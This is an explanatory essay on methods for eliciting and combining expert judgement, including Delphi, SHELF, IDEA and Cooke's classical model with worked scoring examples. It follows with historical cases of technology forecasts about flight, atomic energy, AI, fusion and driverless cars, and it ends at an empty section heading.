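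In *Expert Elicitation*, Colson and Cooke (2018) say that structured expert judgement is best suited to quantities that scientists could measure in theory but not in practice, such as the toxicity of a new substance in people. It is unnecessary for the speed of light, which physicists can measure, and unsuitable for the behaviour of a god, on which there is no scientific expertise. The price of fusion electricity in 2045 is a harder case because it depends partly on engineering and partly on what governments and investors do. Colson and Cooke warn that there may be no predictive expertise about outcomes that depend heavily on behaviour.

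In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission became the first body to try to standardise the use of expert judgement. It found large differences between its experts, which raised the question of how to combine them. Some organisers get the experts to work towards a common answer. Others keep the answers separate and combine them with a formula. The four best-known protocols handle this differently:

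| Protocol | Do the experts talk to each other? | How the answers become one | Are the experts tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | No, they read anonymous summaries | Repeated rounds, then often a median | No |
| SHELF | Yes, with a facilitator | The group agrees on one distribution | No |
| IDEA | Yes, between two private estimates | A formula combines the second estimates | Optional |
| Classical model | Little, beyond training and briefing | A formula gives more weight to better scores | Yes |

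### Delphi

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the Delphi method at RAND in the 1950s. In an early trial they asked seven experts how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output by a given amount, which nobody could settle by experiment. A typical Delphi study runs like this:

1. Each expert answers the same questionnaire alone.
2. A facilitator summarises the answers without names, for example as a median and a range, often with the reasons people gave.
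3. Each expert reads the summary and may change their answer.
4. The facilitator repeats the process until the answers settle down or the planned number of rounds is over.

Anonymity lets a junior engineer disagree with a famous professor, and lets the professor change position without embarrassment. It should also help when doubters at a workshop stay silent because each is waiting for someone else to speak first.

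The feedback can bring forecasts closer together without making them more accurate. Suppose five engineers forecast that a fusion plant will open in 2035, 2040, 2045, 2060 and 2080. The facilitator reports the median, 2045, and everyone moves halfway towards it. The range shrinks from 45 years to about 22, but the median is still 2045. If the plant opens in 2060, the median is 15 years too early in both rounds, even though the narrower range makes the group look more certain in the second.

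Harold Sackman of RAND argued in 1974 that Delphi put pressure on panellists to conform and that the resulting agreement was no evidence of truth. But when Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments in 1999, they found that Delphi groups usually did better than the plain average of people's first answers. Hanea and colleagues conclude from this literature that accuracy can improve over the rounds, but convergence does not guarantee that it will.

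Delphi can improve a forecast if the people who know least revise their estimates most, because the median then shifts towards those who know more. Experts can only work out who knows more if they see each other's reasons, and Hanea and colleagues report growing evidence that feedback needs to include reasoning as well as numbers. Confidence is a worse guide than reasoning. *Past speculations of the future*, a review of methods for forecasting health technologies, reports that in large Delphi studies of future technology in Germany in 1993 and Austria in 1998, participants who rated themselves most knowledgeable tended to be more optimistic than those who rated themselves slightly lower. If confident participants keep their estimates while others revise theirs, the panel will drift towards the optimists, whether or not they are right.

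Written rounds also make misunderstandings hard to clear up. Hanea and colleagues describe a team that used Delphi to collect whole probability distributions and had long delays, possibly because the experts could not discuss what the questions meant with each other or the facilitator.

### Discussion with a facilitator

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) brings experts together in a meeting. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) describes the steps. The facilitator first trains the experts in probability and takes them through a practice problem. The experts then tell each other about their expertise, evidence and any interests in the outcome. Each expert privately writes down a minimum, maximum, median and two quartiles for the quantity being estimated. The facilitator fits a curve to each person's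 numbers, shows everyone the curves, and starts a discussion about why they differ. Finally, the group agrees on one distribution, and the facilitator checks its implications with them ("so you think there is a one in ten chance that it costs more than this?") so they can revise it if they want to.

Experts who disagree strongly may never agree on one curve that represents their own opinions. The facilitator therefore asks them what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. A pessimist about fusion can accept that such an observer would give the optimists' views some weight, and so agree to the curve without giving up their own view.

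A SHELF group can't be as vague as a committee drafting a joint report, because each member must decide whether they believe a figure such as a median of $90 per megawatt-hour before endorsing it. The facilitator still has to keep a loud or senior member from deciding for everyone. A reader who sees only the final curve cannot tell whether a wide spread reflects shared doubt or disagreement between two camps.

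In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate), experts discuss the question but do not have to agree. Each expert first investigates the question and answers it alone. The group then sees everyone's answers and discusses them with a facilitator, in person or online. Each expert then makes a second estimate in private, and the organisers aggregate these with a formula. When the question is about the probability of an event, each expert gives the lowest plausible figure, then the highest, and then a best estimate, because people who start with a best estimate tend to stay too close to it.

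Discussion might make experts' errors more alike, which would reduce the effective number of independent opinions. Hanea and colleagues argue that the information gained from discussion is worth this risk, and report that the correlation between participants' answers was effectively the same before and after it. Their data came from the American intelligence forecasting tournament that also produced the superforecasters. About 150 people answered at least one of 155 questions, such as whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan before April 2013. Most of the questions came due within a year. The finding may not carry over to technology, because people who discuss a new reactor have less fresh news to share and more theories in common.

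### The classical model

Delphi, SHELF and IDEA do not settle which experts to believe. In the 1980s Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, proposed testing the experts. His method, the classical model, scores each expert on questions with known answers and uses the scores to weight that expert's answers to the questions being studied. Scientists have used it to assess nuclear safety, food poisoning and, during a long eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat, volcanic hazards.

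Each expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile for every quantity, so the true value should lie between the first and the last nine times out of ten. The questionnaire mixes target questions, which the study is meant to answer, with calibration questions, whose true answers the organisers know or will soon learn. One panel of 48 experts on foodborne illness had to estimate how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for *Salmonella* in 2016. Experts can reason about a good calibration question but can't look up or remember the answer.

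**Statistical accuracy.** An expert's three percentiles divide the possible values into four intervals. If the expert's probabilities are right, the true values should fall in those intervals 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. After, say, ten calibration questions, the analyst counts how many fell in each, and writes *s* for the observed share and *p* for the expected share. The mismatch is

mismatch = 2 × number of questions × sum over the four intervals of [ *s* × ln(*s* / *p*) ]

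An expert who is too sure of themselves will give narrow ranges, and too many true values will land outside them. Suppose the ten values fall 3, 2, 2 and 3 times in the four intervals. Then

mismatch = 20 × [ 0.3 ln(0.3/0.05) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.45) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.45) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.05) ] = 15.0

The statistical accuracy score is the probability that chance alone would produce a mismatch at least this large if the expert's probabilities were right. The analyst calculates it from the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. For a mismatch of 15.0, the score is about 0.002, or 1 in 500.

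| True values in each interval | Mismatch | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 2.1 | 0.55 |
| 1, 6, 2, 1 | 3.0 | 0.39 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |

With ten questions, the highest possible calibration score is 0.83, because ten values can't split exactly into shares of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, advise against reading much into the gap between 0.83 and 0.39. The chi-square curve is a rough approximation for so few questions, and experts with either score are well calibrated. A score below 0.05, however, does suggest poor calibration.

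**Information.** An expert could score well on accuracy by giving very wide ranges, which would be of little use to anyone. The classical model therefore also scores how concentrated each expert's distribution is. The analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's answers and the true value, and extends it by 10% at each end. (For a percentage, the analyst can simply use 0 to 100.) The information score compares the expert's distribution with one that is spread evenly over this whole interval:

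information = sum over the four intervals of [ *p* × ln(*p* / share of the whole interval that it covers) ]

Suppose three experts estimate a percentage and all give a median of 30. Ana's range runs from 10 to 50, Bo's from 20 to 40 and Cem's from 25 to 35. Their information scores are 0.58, 1.16 and 1.77, so each halving of the range adds about 0.6. The score doesn't depend on whether the true value falls inside the range, so an expert can get a high score just by giving a narrow one.

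**Weights and cutoff.** An expert's weight is their statistical accuracy multiplied by their average information score, or zero if their accuracy is below a cutoff. Suppose Ana, Bo and Cem answered all ten calibration questions with ranges like these, and earned three of the accuracy scores from the table above:

| Expert | Statistical accuracy | Information | Product | Share of the weight, before any cutoff |
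|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 51% |
| Bo | 0.39 | 1.16 | 0.45 | 48% |
| Cem | 0.002 | 1.77 | 0.003 | 0.3% |

Cem's confidence does not make up for his low accuracy score. In real panels, information scores differ between experts by a factor of about three, while accuracy scores differ by factors of thousands or more, so accuracy nearly always decides the weights. Bo gets almost as much weight as Ana because both are accurate and his ranges are half as wide as hers.

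To choose the cutoff, analysts try different values, combine the experts who remain, and score each combination on the calibration questions as if it were one more expert. They keep the cutoff whose combination has the highest product of accuracy and information. Here any cutoff between 0.002 and 0.39 would remove Cem, and a higher one would leave only Ana. *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, a technical guide to the method, explains that the cutoff also stops experts from raising their expected score by reporting something other than what they believe. Brier wanted to avoid the same problem in scoring weather forecasts. Analysts may give a good expert zero weight if the others already cover what that person knows.

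The analyst then uses the weights to average the experts' probabilities for the target question. If Ana thinks there is a 30% chance that a plant will sell electricity for less than $100 per megawatt-hour and Bo thinks there is a 50% chance, the combined answer without Cem is about 40%. In a common variant, the weights differ from question to question, so an expert who gives a wide range on one question counts for less on it.

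### Averaging guesses and averaging distributions

Averaging experts' probability distributions gives different results from averaging their percentiles. Suppose one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging the percentiles at the ends gives a range of 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either expert's range and lies outside both. Averaging the probabilities gives each expert's range roughly half a chance, so the combined 90% range runs from about 0 to about 11 and shows that the experts disagree. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report that across 33 studies, combinations made by averaging percentiles scored below 0.05 for statistical accuracy in 18 and below 0.001 in nine.

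The method of combining experts' judgements also changes the best guess. On the ground-beef question, the true number of positive samples was 200, but the average of the 48 experts' medians was 533. The median of their combined distribution was quite close to 200, with or without performance weights.

In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) compared averaging experts' medians with combining their probability distributions, using 580 calibration questions answered by 530 experts in 49 studies. The typical error of the averaged medians was 1.46 times that of the equally weighted distributions and 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted ones. They describe the second figure as a 65% reduction in error, but a ratio of 1.65 means that the error was about 39% smaller. The performance-weighted distributions may also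 look more accurate than they are, because they used the same questions to set the weights and measure the errors. This doesn't affect the ratio of 1.46, because equal weights don't depend on performance. Both ratios use the mean of the experts' estimates as the benchmark, however, while many surveys report the median.

In a later paper Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, argues that adding experts makes averaged guesses worse. The reason is that experts' errors have fat tails, meaning that very large errors are much more common than in a bell curve. A few enormous errors can then outweigh all the others instead of cancelling out. Suppose the true answer is 200. In a typical panel most people say 200, about one in ten is too high by a factor of 10, one in a hundred by a factor of 100, and so on:

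| Panel | Answers | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 experts | 9 say 200, 1 says 2,000 | 380 |
| 100 experts | 90 say 200, 9 say 2,000, 1 says 20,000 | 560 |
| 1,000 experts | 900 say 200, 90 say 2,000, 9 say 20,000, 1 says 200,000 | 740 |

A larger panel is more likely to include someone who is extremely wrong, and each tenfold increase in panel size adds 180 to the average. Cooke used simulations to show that averages of fat-tailed errors may not converge, and found similarly fat tails in decades of real expert forecasts. Greater diversity in the panel also made averaged guesses worse. When experts gave probability distributions, both larger and more diverse panels improved the statistical accuracy of the combined distribution, and better accuracy was associated with smaller errors.

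Cooke concludes that analysts should not combine point estimates by any formula. The case is stronger against the mean than against the median, which stays at 200 in every row of the table. The median would fail if most of the panel were wrong in the same direction, but then the combined distribution would probably be wrong too.

### How well the weights work

Many experts expressed uncertainty poorly on these tests. Only 140 of the 530 experts (26%) had a statistical accuracy score of at least 0.05. Hanea and Nane found nearly the same share, 27%, among 322 experts in studies from before 2006. In the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined, the best expert on a panel typically had an accuracy score 890,000 times the worst expert's.

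A fair test of the weights requires questions that were not used to set them. The true answers to the target questions are usually unknown, so researchers split the calibration questions. With ten questions, they set the weights on eight, score the combination on the other two, and repeat this for all 45 ways of choosing the eight. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi did this for the 49 studies, using accuracy multiplied by information as the score. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this lopsided would occur less than once in five million times.

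Performance weighting had the advantage because its ranges were narrower and so more informative. The gain was largest in panels with one excellent expert. Equal weights were slightly more accurate on the held-out questions, with an average score of 0.54 against 0.43, though both scores are good. Someone who wants only a cautious range therefore loses little by weighting everyone equally.

Differences between experts might still be due to luck. To test this, Cooke and colleagues created 1,000 imaginary panels for each study by randomly reassigning the real answers to each question, so that an imaginary expert might have one person's answer to the first question and another person's answer to the second. If only luck separated the experts, the real panel's average accuracy should have been in the top 5% of the shuffled results in two or three studies. It did so in 20 studies. They estimated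 that luck could explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels, where weighting the experts would gain nothing.

Most of this validation comes from the method's inventor and his collaborators. Tests by outsiders have been less favourable. Robert Clemen, who first asked whether the weights worked on new questions, found in 2008 that they beat equal weights in nine of 14 studies, which is not statistically significant. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng studied up to 40 of the older studies and, according to Williams and colleagues, found that performance weights and equal weights did about equally well. Clemen, like Lin and Cheng, removed one question at a time, while Cooke's team held out a fifth of the questions. The older studies also varied widely in design, with between five and 55 calibration questions. Cooke has published the data, so sceptics can test the newer studies too.

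Williams and colleagues compared the classical model with SHELF in a 2019 elicitation for a clinical trial of a new test for motor neurone disease. They used both methods with the same experts and the same questions with known answers. Equal weights, the classical model and SHELF all beat the individual experts, and SHELF did best. This is weak evidence about which method is better in general, because the study used one panel on one day and the experts had answered the questions privately before discussing them.

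### Calibration questions for things that do not exist

For a new technology, the hardest step is finding calibration questions that resemble the target. Hanea and Nane prefer predictions in the same field whose answers will arrive shortly after the elicitation. Their second choice is unpublished facts from that field or predictions in a neighbouring one, and their last resort is unpublished facts from a neighbouring field. When biologists needed to judge how a parasite affects an oyster species it had only recently begun to infect, the analysts asked them calibration questions about other pairings of parasite and oyster.

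Fusion engineers could forecast the results of an experiment due next month, and those who did well would show that they understand plasma and have a sense of how much to trust that understanding. But the price of fusion electricity in 2045 will also depend on interest rates, construction firms, safety rules and the price of competing power. Hanea and Nane say there is no reason to assume that skill at one kind of task transfers to another. They cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving percentiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other.

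Defenders of the classical model can reply that equal weighting also rests on an assumption, that the experts are about equally good, and that this was false in most of the panels Cooke and colleagues tested. Searching for calibration questions also forces the organisers to make their target questions precise. Both points are fair, but they don't show that the best forecaster of next month's experiment is the best forecaster of prices in 2045. The shuffling and split-sample tests compare calibration questions only with others from the same study. For targets decades away, nobody will be able to check for a long time whether skill on the calibration questions carries over. Calibration questions can still identify experts whose ranges are far too narrow, and that may be their safest use for technology.

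The small number of questions is another problem. Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe calculated that an analyst would need 1,546 judgements to detect a difference of 0.1 in calibration between experts, but most studies use about ten questions. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15. Defenders of the model reply that it doesn't need to detect small differences, because experts' scores often differ by a factor of thousands.

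Weights can still change sharply when the questions change. In a 2018 study of melting ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 calibration questions. Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights using each of the 560 possible sets of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 1, so leaving out a different three questions could have excluded an expert's answers from the panel's result or made it depend on them alone. The researchers accept that their tests support the method in general, not any particular set of weights. An official who commissions one study will get only one set, so it would be sensible to ask for the equally weighted result as well and see whether the decision changes.

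Structured elicitation is also expensive. Analysts interview experts individually or bring them together for a workshop, and someone who understands both the subject and the statistics has to write the questions. This limits how many experts a study can include and how often anyone can repeat it.

### Hybrids for new technology

Technical experts who forecast a technology's cost or performance are often overconfident, partly because factors other than the technology affect the result. One proposed hybrid method combines their judgements with those of experts on adoption and public policy, going back and forth between the two groups. For a reactor, engineers might estimate construction costs, policy specialists might point out that licensing could add ten years, and the engineers might then revise their estimates.

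In a pilot study for this approach, some forecasters received briefings on the policy, economic and social factors that might affect a technology. They gave wider ranges than forecasters who had no help. The wider ranges are probably an improvement, since experts' ranges are usually too narrow. But the pilot does not show that they were more accurate, and a briefing that only made people nervous would also have widened their ranges.

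Another hybrid method asks experts about a technology's characteristics instead of its future cost. Mueller, Steffen and Schmidt (2026), in *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, cite evidence that experts can judge these characteristics reliably but predict costs poorly when asked directly, especially for young technologies. The method comes from Sievert, Schmidt and Steffen (2024), in *Considering technology characteristics to project future costs of direct air capture*, which covers machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Experts rate how complex each component's design is and how much engineers must customise it for each site. The researchers then look up how fast costs have fallen for mature technologies with similar ratings.

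The link between the ratings and the cost is the experience curve. For many technologies, cost falls by a roughly constant percentage, the experience rate, each time the total capacity ever built doubles:

cost after *d* doublings = starting cost × (1 − experience rate)^*d*

Solar panels are simple and nearly identical everywhere, and their costs have fallen quickly. Nuclear plants are complex, and engineers often redesign them for each site. A small difference in the experience rate, the percentage by which cost falls with each doubling of capacity, leads to a large difference in cost after many doublings. If a machine removes carbon dioxide for $800 a tonne and capacity grows a thousandfold (about ten doublings), the cost falls to about $279 at an experience rate of 10% and to about $86 at 20%.

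For direct air capture, Sievert's team projected costs of $226 to $544 a tonne for machines that absorb carbon dioxide with a liquid, and $230 to $835 for those that use a solid, once capacity reaches a billion tonnes a year, according to *Review of Economics and Policies of Carbon Dioxide Removal*. The team also applied the method retrospectively to concentrated solar power, onshore wind and solar panels, and the projected ranges overlapped with 83 to 100% of the actual costs. As with the classical model, the method's inventors ran this test themselves. All three technologies had reached the market, so the test can't show how the method handles technologies that people gave up on.

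Mueller and colleagues, two of whom developed the method, used it on geothermal power. Costs of ordinary geothermal plants have risen about 20% for each doubling of capacity since 1950, largely because developers used the best sites first. Eleven experts compared these plants with two newer designs, one that fractures hot rock and one that circulates fluid through sealed wells. On a scale from 1 to 3, they rated the newer designs as more complex (2.5 and 2.4, against 2.0) and as needing about as much customisation (2.4 and 2.2, against 2.4). Mueller and colleagues concluded that costs are unlikely to fall quickly worldwide, although they may in places with uniform geology and an oil industry, such as parts of the United States. In 2024 the International Energy Agency, which had asked experts for cost forecasts, projected that costs could fall by up to 80% by 2035.

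The two approaches disagree about the same technology, and the next decade should show which was more accurate. But the ratings give a cost for each level of capacity, not for each date. Forecasting the cost of geothermal power in 2035 therefore also requires estimating how many plants will exist by then, which takes the same knowledge of policy and demand that the first hybrid is meant to include.

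## Cases where apparent agreement about a technology was wrong

The geothermal experts' cost forecasts cannot be judged for years, but forecasts about older technologies can be judged now. Writers who distrust expert opinion often cite the same examples, such as the physicists who dismissed the aeroplane and atomic power. To judge whether any of these was a failed consensus, a reader needs to know who held the view, what shows that many other experts shared it, whether they gave a date, and what evidence they had. Some of the best-known cases rest on a few sentences from one or two famous men.

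### Flight

In 1896, Baden Baden-Powell, an army officer who had lifted men into the air with kites, had just taken over the Aeronautical Society, which was close to collapse, and was asking leading scientists to join. Lord Kelvin, one of Britain's most eminent physicists, declined in a private letter of 8 December, which Pritchard prints in *Major B. F. S. Baden-Powell, Honorary Fellow*. Kelvin wrote that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith in aerial navigation other than ballooning," but gave no reasons or timeframe for this view. A blunter sentence, that heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible, is also attributed to him, usually without a source.

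Simon Newcomb, the best-known American astronomer of his time, gave reasons for his doubts about flying machines in "Is the Airship Coming?" (*McClure's Magazine*, September 1901). He argued that doubling every dimension of a flying machine multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four, so each square foot of wing has to carry twice as much. He therefore expected the smallest machines to fly first, and the first successful one to be made by a watchmaker and carry nothing heavier than an insect. He thought carrying a man would require a new metal or a new force. He didn't say when either might be found, though he allowed that physicists might one day learn to control gravity.

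Octave Chanute, an engineer who collected the results of other people's experiments, accepted the same law and reached a different conclusion. In the *Conclusion* of his 1894 book *Progress in Flying Machines*, he pointed out that nobody yet knew what limit the law would set on size, and he advised inventors to build the smallest machine that could carry one person. He then worked out how heavy its engine could be, by multiplying the weight that one horsepower can hold up in level flight by the share of the total weight left over for the engine and its fuel:

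| Type of machine | Pounds held up per horsepower | Share left for the engine | Heaviest usable engine, in pounds per horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating screws | 45 | 1/3 | 15 |
| Flapping wings | 100 | 1/4 | 25 |
| Fixed wings | 100 | 1/2 | 50 |

The lightest steam engines already weighed between 8 and 11 pounds per horsepower, so power no longer looked like the obstacle. Chanute thought balance was the most important remaining problem, because poor balance had caused almost every failure in practice.

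On 17 December 1903 the Wright brothers flew a fixed-wing machine that weighed roughly 750 pounds with its pilot. Its engine gave about 12 horsepower and weighed about 180 pounds, or 15 pounds per horsepower. Chanute's figure of 100 pounds held up by each horsepower was too high, since the machine managed only about 62, but his figures left enough margin for flight to be possible anyway. The wings were cloth stretched over a wooden frame, and wire bracing gave them the stiffness that Newcomb had expected only from a new metal.

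Most of the evidence that people agreed with Kelvin and Newcomb about flight comes from enthusiasts who disagreed with them. In his *Opening Address* to an 1893 conference in Chicago, Chanute said that people generally thought of students of flight as "cranks". The inventor Hiram Maxim recalled that when he began his experiments, few people believed a large heavier-than-air machine could ever lift itself. Smithsonian Magazine's *I Have Today Seen Wilbur Wright and his Great White Bird* quotes Orville Wright's recollection that flight was "generally looked upon as an impossibility". Successful inventors have some reason to remember their doubters as numerous. Still, the three accounts agree, and the Aeronautical Society had only 39 members in March 1897, so doubt was probably common.

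Nobody counted how many experts doubted that flight was possible, and it's hard to say who should have been counted. Chanute thought the mechanical difficulties had deterred many competent men from considering the problem. Many of the eminent doubters had therefore never worked on flight. The people who had worked on it were mostly hopeful, partly because anyone who thought it hopeless had no reason to start.

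Forecasts that gave a timeframe did no better. On 9 October 1903, after Samuel Langley's aircraft fell into the Potomac River, a mocking *New York Times* editorial suggested that a working flying machine might take between one and ten million years. The Wright brothers flew 69 days later. According to Todayinsci's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright*, Wilbur confessed that he had told his brother in 1901 that man would not fly for fifty years. He probably had better information than any other forecaster, but his estimate was too long by a factor of about 20.

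### Atomic energy

On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, opened a discussion on splitting atoms at a British Association meeting in Leicester (*Atomic Transmutation*, 1933). Accounts of what he said about atomic power differ. *Nature*, quoted by the physics blog Backreaction (2011), reported a few days later that he had given a "timely word of warning" to people who hoped for it, because such hopes were "the merest moonshine". A cable in the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) reported that he claimed experiments had already proved this. According to *Lord Rutherford of Nelson, His 1908 Nobel Prize in Chemistry* (2008), he said people could not control atomic energy well enough for it to have commercial value, and added, "I believe we are not likely ever to be able to do so".

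The physicist Edward Teller gave yet another version in an interview for Web of Stories. He remembered Rutherford spending at least twenty minutes on the "complete fools" who thought anyone could release nuclear energy. If this was the same talk, Teller remembered a single sentence as most of a lecture. He was also unsure when he had heard it.

Rutherford had good evidence about the method he was discussing. The year before, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, who worked in his laboratory, had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. At 250,000 volts, about one proton in a billion split a nucleus. Each proton carried 0.25 million electronvolts (the unit physicists use for the energy of particles), so a billion of them carried 250 million. The one that hit released about 17 million electronvolts:

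energy out / energy in = 17 million / (1 billion × 0.25 million) ≈ 0.00000007

The experiment returned less than a ten-millionth of the energy it used. Backreaction compares running a power station this way to fuelling an engine with antimatter made in a particle accelerator, and describes Rutherford's remark as perfectly reasonable in context.

Historians have also asked whether the remark was his whole opinion. The blog cites a paper by John Jenkin, *Atomic Energy is "Moonshine": What did Rutherford Really Mean?*, which argues that he was well aware of what atomic energy might do. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* similarly argues that Rutherford understood how much energy the nucleus held and feared that someone would release it before nations had learned to live in peace. If so, he was playing down in public something he took seriously in private. However, *The Power of the Atom*, a 1923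 press report, describes him as already unsure that people could tame the atom, while the public looked forward to it.

There is little evidence that other physicists agreed with Rutherford. Albert Einstein did tell reporters in Pittsburgh in December 1934 that splitting atoms by bombardment was like shooting at birds in the dark in a country with few birds. But he and Rutherford were the two most famous physicists alive, and writers usually quote one or both of them to represent the whole profession.

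Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Berlin, was in London that autumn and later recalled thinking about Rutherford's remark as he walked the streets. He saw a way around the problem using neutrons, which have no electric charge and so aren't repelled by nuclei. If a neutron could make a nucleus release two more neutrons, those two would release four, and so on. After 80 doublings there would be about 1.2 × 10²⁴ neutrons, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. The experimenter would have to supply only the first neutron, so the energy lost in the proton beam would no longer matter. But in 1933 Szilard knew of no element that behaved like this, so a physicist could reasonably have thought he was unlikely to succeed. He spent the next few years investigating the wrong elements.

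Physicists in those years did share a mistaken belief, that bombarding uranium with neutrons produced heavier elements, and there is better evidence for this than for any agreement with Rutherford. In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome fired neutrons at uranium and concluded that they had made new, heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack proposed that same year that the nucleus had broken into large pieces, a process now called fission, but almost nobody followed this up. Fermi won the 1938 Nobel Prize in physics partly for the supposed new elements. Within two weeks of the ceremony, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that uranium was producing barium, an element little more than half as heavy, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained that the nucleus had split. *Nuclear History, Politics, and Futures from (A)toms-to(Z)oom* (2021), which describes a university course on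 nuclear history, presents these events as vindicating Szilard's idea.

Szilard persuaded Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt, dated 2 August 1939, warning that Germany might build a bomb. *The atomic bomb* (2026) reports that the American government first responded with a grant of $6,000 for uranium and graphite, since physicists believed that a bomb would need several tons of natural uranium. On 2 December 1942, a little over nine years after Rutherford's talk, a reactor in Chicago produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction. Atomic energy took longer to become commercially valuable, and Britain's Calder Hall station began supplying the public grid in 1956. If Rutherford meant only that firing protons at atoms would never be a practical source of energy, he was right.

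### Thinking machines

Optimists more often gave dates. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that within twenty years, or by 1985, machines would be able to do any work a man can do. His forecast was about what machines could do. He did not expect mass unemployment, because he thought people would keep the jobs in which their advantage over machines was greatest.

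In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and would find and prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer first beat the reigning chess champion in a match in 1997, almost thirty years after their deadline.

Simon had real evidence for his forecast. In 1956 he, Newell and the programmer Cliff Shaw had written a program that proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a work of logic. But he extrapolated from puzzles with exact rules to "any work", which includes recognising a face and walking across a cluttered room. Those tasks turned out to be much harder for machines, partly because nobody could write down the rules for them.

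Other leading researchers were nearly as confident. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. But the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had attacked such claims in a 1965 paper for RAND, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, and an early poll suggests that many computer scientists were also cautious. In 1972 the British researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists when machines would reach adult human intelligence. Almost none expected it in less than twenty years, and the rest were divided among twenty years, fifty years and more than fifty. Opinions may have cooled in the seven years between Simon's book and the poll, but the poll doesn't support the idea that the field as a whole expected success by 1985.

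### Fusion power

Homi Bhabha, the physicist who led India's atomic programme, presided over a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva in August 1955. He predicted there that someone would find a way to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. He had one strong piece of evidence, the hydrogen bomb, which had shown that fusion releases enormous energy. The remaining task was to release that energy slowly inside a machine.

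Two and a half years later, British scientists announced results from a fusion machine called ZETA that seemed to show the first steps toward controlled fusion. Cockcroft, who by then ran Britain's atomic research establishment, told reporters he was 90% certain that the neutrons from ZETA came from fusion. Within months, his own scientists found that most did not. His forecast had a poor Brier score of 0.81, though one miss can't show that he was badly calibrated.

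Fusion is the only optimistic case here in which governments committed to dates. In 1976 American officials drew up a plan with several levels of spending. They expected a demonstration power plant to run by 1990 at the highest level, by 2005 at a moderate level, and never at the lowest. A law of 1980 then set the goal of a demonstration plant around the turn of the century. Congress did not provide the money, so the dates that assumed generous funding were never fairly tested. People who cite those dates as failed forecasts usually leave out the funding condition, but the dates don't prove that fusion lacked only money either, since nobody knows whether the higher budgets would have worked.

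Whether Bhabha was wrong depends on what he meant by releasing fusion energy. A European machine, the Joint European Torus, produced more than a million watts of controlled fusion power for a couple of seconds in 1991, sixteen years after his deadline. In 1997 it reached 16 million watts while absorbing about 24 million watts of heating. In 2022 an American laboratory got 3.15 megajoules from a fuel pellet after its lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules, but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid. More than fifty years after Bhabha's deadline, no fusion plant sells electricity.

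### Driverless cars

In September 2012, at the signing of a California law on self-driving cars, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. In August 2016, Ford announced that it would have fully autonomous cars, without steering wheels, carrying passengers for a ride service in 2021. In April 2019, Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Journalists could combine such statements and write that the industry expected driverless cars by about 2020.

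All three statements came from people with something to sell. Specialists were more cautious. At a 2014 symposium on automated vehicles in San Francisco, the organisers asked about 500 experts when they would trust a fully robotic car to take their children to school. More than half answered 2030 at the earliest, a fifth said not until 2040, and about one in ten said never. The question covers trust as well as feasibility, so a few respondents may have expected such cars to exist sooner. In 2016 the engineer Steven Shladover, who had worked on automated driving at Berkeley for decades, wrote that cars able to drive themselves in every situation would not arrive until about 2075.

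Engineers distinguish a car that can drive itself anywhere from one that can do so only within a mapped area and in suitable weather. In October 2020 Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix. By spring 2025 it was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week in a few American cities. The forecast "driverless cars by 2020" was right if it meant taxis in one city, but badly wrong if it meant that ordinary buyers would own such cars. A city planner deciding whether to build a parking garage needed to know about ownership.

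The executives' evidence was many miles of successful test driving, mostly on roads their engineers had chosen. But a car also has to handle rare events, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light, and a company can test for years without encountering most of them.

### The scaling wall

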